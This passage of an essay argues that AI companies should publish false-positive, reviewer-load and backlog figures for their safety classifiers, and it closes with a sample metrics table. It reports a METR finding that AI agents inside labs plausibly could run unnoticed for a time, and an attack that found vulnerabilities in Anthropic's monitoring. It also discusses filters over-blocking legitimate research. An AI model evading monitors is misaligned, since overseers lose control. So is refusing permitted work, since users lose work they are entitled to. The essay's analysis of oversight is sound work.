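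At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, its sepsis model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Clinicians who responded only to a patient's first alert would have to evaluate eight patients to find one who had or would develop sepsis. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one. Both figures describe the same model at the same threshold, so a company that reports a number needed to review must also explain what counts as a review and what counts as a find.

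The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The Michigan team could test it because the hospital knew which of its patients had developed sepsis. An AI company's customers rarely have a similar record of which conversations were harmful.

### Why recall cannot rank two systems

One argument for reporting reviewer load and benign blocking by default is that readers can learn little about a safety system from recall alone. Suppose two companies each handle a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and both report 95% recall. The first uses filter A, which has a false-positive rate of 1% and produces 10,094 flags a day. The second uses a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which produces 1,095. If each company has 112 reviewers working six hours a day, the first can spend about four minutes on each flag and the second about 37. The second system is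 very likely to catch more harmful conversations, but readers couldn't see that from the published recall.

Companies may reply that publishing more figures won't make their filters comparable, because their users differ. The same filter will flag many more benign messages on a service for chemists than on one for schoolchildren. Precision is especially hard to compare, because a company that attracts more criminals could appear to have the better filter.

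A shared test would remove some of these differences. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, keep a set of verified material on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results in a standard format, without handling illegal images. A similar server could hold harmless questions from virologists and security specialists, to measure which filters block them most often. This would test only the classifiers, not the human reviewers, so it could not replace figures from a company's own review queue.

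Those figures are useful even without a comparison between companies. If the number of flags per reviewer-hour rises from 14 to 40 in a year, reviewers have much less time for each flag. The Commission noticed X's staff cuts by comparing the company's figures with its own earlier ones.

The risk that a miss could kill thousands of people is a good reason to accept a high benign blocking rate in some cases, but not to keep the rate secret. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic said it had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might help someone create a new kind of biological weapon. Doing so could have "serious costs to society" by slowing beneficial research, and Anthropic was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth that. Outsiders can't assess that judgement unless they know how much legitimate research the filters block.

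When a person has to confirm each flag, false positives use up reviewers' time, so they matter even to someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes.

### What only the developer can measure

Outsiders can measure some benign blocking by sending a model harmless questions and counting the refusals, as Vals AI did with Claude Fable 5. They can't count flags that don't interrupt the conversation, time the reviewers or see how long the queue is. Even an organisation that receives the flags may not know how many are wrong, as NCMEC's experience with Amazon's reports showed.

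Companies that use someone else's classifier also lack the error rates they need. According to François and colleagues, safety teams without this information set thresholds incorrectly and assign reviewers to the wrong work, and some abandon the tool. They don't count how often this happens, but base the claim on their experience in the field. One of them previously led Anthropic's safeguards team.

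François and colleagues partly attribute the silence to a lack of competition. Fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new abuse images, so customers have little power to demand better information. Developers also hesitate to publish first, because imperfect results look bad when rivals have published nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and legal liability. Publishing first can put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI disclosed in its model card that its classifier finds fewer of the abuse images tagged as Black, but readers can't tell whether other classifiers do better or worse. If every developer had to publish by default, candid companies would no longer be at this disadvantage.

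Publishing some figures could help attackers much more than publishing others. A benign blocking rate adds little to what attackers can learn by testing the filter. The age of the backlog is more sensitive. If attackers learn that flags wait nine hours for review, they know roughly how long they have before anyone looks, and they could send decoys to further slow reviewers who are already behind.

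François and colleagues answer that attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that good security uses several layers of defence instead of relying on secrecy. This rebuts the case for publishing nothing, but it doesn't show that every figure is safe to publish immediately. Anthropic's August report gives the monitors' sampling rates but leaves the simple ways of disabling the monitoring out of the public version, according to ai.rud.is. A company could likewise publish the size of its backlog three months late, or as a range.

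### What happens when nobody reports false positives

If the public sees only recall, a company looks better whenever it lowers its threshold. The extra false positives burden users, reviewers and outside bodies but don't appear in the published results. The incentive to hide benign blocking is weaker, because blocked users complain and may switch to a competitor. Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks within two months of launch, although no law required it to report them. Users don't notice when a review queue is overloaded, so the case for mandatory figures is stronger for reviewer load than for benign blocking.

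Some evidence suggests that publishing unflattering figures leads companies to improve. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research that links greater transparency in other kinds of image recognition to a reduction in racial bias. Developers can reduce racial bias by retraining the classifier, but reviewer load may be harder to reduce because hiring more reviewers adds a monthly expense.

Companies may also improve the number without improving the system. They could lower benign blocking by raising the threshold, which would miss more harm. They could also close flags automatically before counting them, or reclassify wrong blocks as intended policy, much as Anthropic's rules already do for penetration testing. Plants have the same problem, because the easiest way to reduce the alarm rate is to switch alarms off. To prevent this, ISA-18.2 requires a documented reason for each alarm and a formal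 review of any change.

A company can make its figures harder to manipulate by publishing them in pairs, such as the number of flags awaiting review and the share of planted test items that reviewers catch. If reviewers shorten the queue by dismissing flags unread, they will also catch a smaller share of the test items. The company could still choose test items that are easy to recognise, so someone outside the company would need to inspect a sample.

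Some systems have no reviewers. A company that automatically blocks every flagged request can report a reviewer load of zero, so that readers know no person checks the blocks. It can also report its benign blocking rate and how many appeals succeed. For a coding agent that asks users for permission, the equivalent figures are the number of prompts per session and the share of dangerous commands that users stop in a test. Anthropic could report how many Safety Cases it raises per million requests, but only its customers know how long the investigations take.

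### Disclosure to auditors and other middle positions

A company could show the figures only to auditors, who would publish their conclusions. *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR examined, among other things, how well the companies monitored the models. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to run on a small scale for a time without human knowledge. The public learned about this serious weakness without being told how to exploit it.

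The value of such an arrangement depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. But an auditor who reads only the company's own account cannot check whether the company's seeded items were realistic or whether its reviewers really read the transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee with more direct access spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities.

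Auditors can't easily meet the needs of everyone who uses the figures. A virologist wants a number for virology, and a bank wants to know how many analysts to hire. A general statement that the safeguards are adequate helps neither.

Companies could also publish everything except specific redactions, and explain those. In an April 2026 report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that is commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. It gives the full text to an internal team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. SB 53 also allows redactions, but developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Under this approach, a company could withhold its current reviewer backlog,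 but it would have to say that it had done so and explain why.

The mildest way to press developers to disclose more is to show customers what is missing. ROOST's free review software, Coop, has a space for a model card beside every outside classifier it connects to. If the developer hasn't supplied one, customers see blank fields, though these don't force the developer to fill them in.

Purely voluntary reports require readers to trust that the company isn't leaving out the worst. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming details it did not have to disclose. He acknowledges that his favourable view depends on that trust. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the whole report and did not.

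Safety reports should probably publish some of these figures and withhold others. Customers and users need benign blocking rates by subject, the number of flags per reviewer-hour and an overall catch rate for seeded items, and these give attackers little help. Current backlogs, gaps in coverage and catch rates for particular weapons are more useful to attackers, so a company could reasonably show them only to auditors who can inspect the underlying records. The public figures would fit on one page, so they would add little to the length of a report like the August one, which Thezvi complains is 186 pages long.

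### A sample report for filter A

Suppose the company with filter A has 120 reviewers on duty every day of a 30-day month. A flagged conversation continues until a reviewer confirms that it is harmful. The company then ends the conversation and suspends the user. As in earlier examples, reviewers recognise 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless ones. The waiting and decision times are invented.

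| Measure | Result for the month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Benign blocking rate | 0.05% | About 15,000 of 30 million harmless conversations, estimated by reviewing a sample of confirmed flags again |
| Flags per reviewer-hour | 14.0 | 302,820 flags in 21,600 hours |
| Median decision time | 2 minutes 30 seconds | All flags |
| Backlog age | Oldest flag: 9 hours | Flags waiting at the end of the month |
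| Seeded-item catch rate | 80% (plausible range 75–84%) | 240 of 300 items |
| End-to-end catch rate | 76% | 95% recall × 80% reviewer detection |

The benign blocking rate looks excellent because its denominator, the total number of harmless conversations, is so large. Reviewers judged about 17,280 conversations harmful during the month, but 87% of those were harmless. The company could truthfully report that it wrongly blocked one in 2,000 harmless conversations, or that nearly nine in ten of its suspensions were mistakes. It should publish both figures, along with separate rates for subjects where blocks are likely to be concentrated, such as virology.

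The number of flags per reviewer-hour is an average, so it doesn't show busy periods. Reviewers might judge eight an hour in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, when they are also more tired. The figure also depends on whether the company counts flags for duplicate images and flags that a second classifier clears before anyone sees them.

The share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the item would be more revealing than the median decision time. Reviewers could close 49% of flags within three seconds and the median could still be two and a half minutes, so that median does not prove that they examine most flags carefully.

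A short backlog can be a bad sign, because reviewers can empty a queue most quickly by dismissing everything in it, and some systems close old flags automatically after a set time. The company should therefore report how many flags expired unread. The age of the oldest flag can also mislead, because one difficult case waiting for a lawyer's opinion could make a fast team look slow.

The seeded-item catch rate is the best check on the other figures. Reviewing 300 seeded items at four minutes each takes only 20 of the month's 21,600 review hours, though writing realistic ones takes longer. But the overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Reviewers could catch 240 of the 300 items even if they caught only three of the ten about biological weapons. The company would also need far more than ten biological weapons items to measure the catch rate for them reliably.

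The end-to-end catch rate comes closest to what the public wants to know, but it is the least certain figure on the page because it combines the errors of two others. The company measured reviewer detection on test items that may be easier than real cases. It measured recall on a labelled test set because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the filter missed in live traffic. If attackers had found new disguises and true recall were only 70%, the end-to-end rate would be 56% instead of 76%, while every other figure in the table would barely change.
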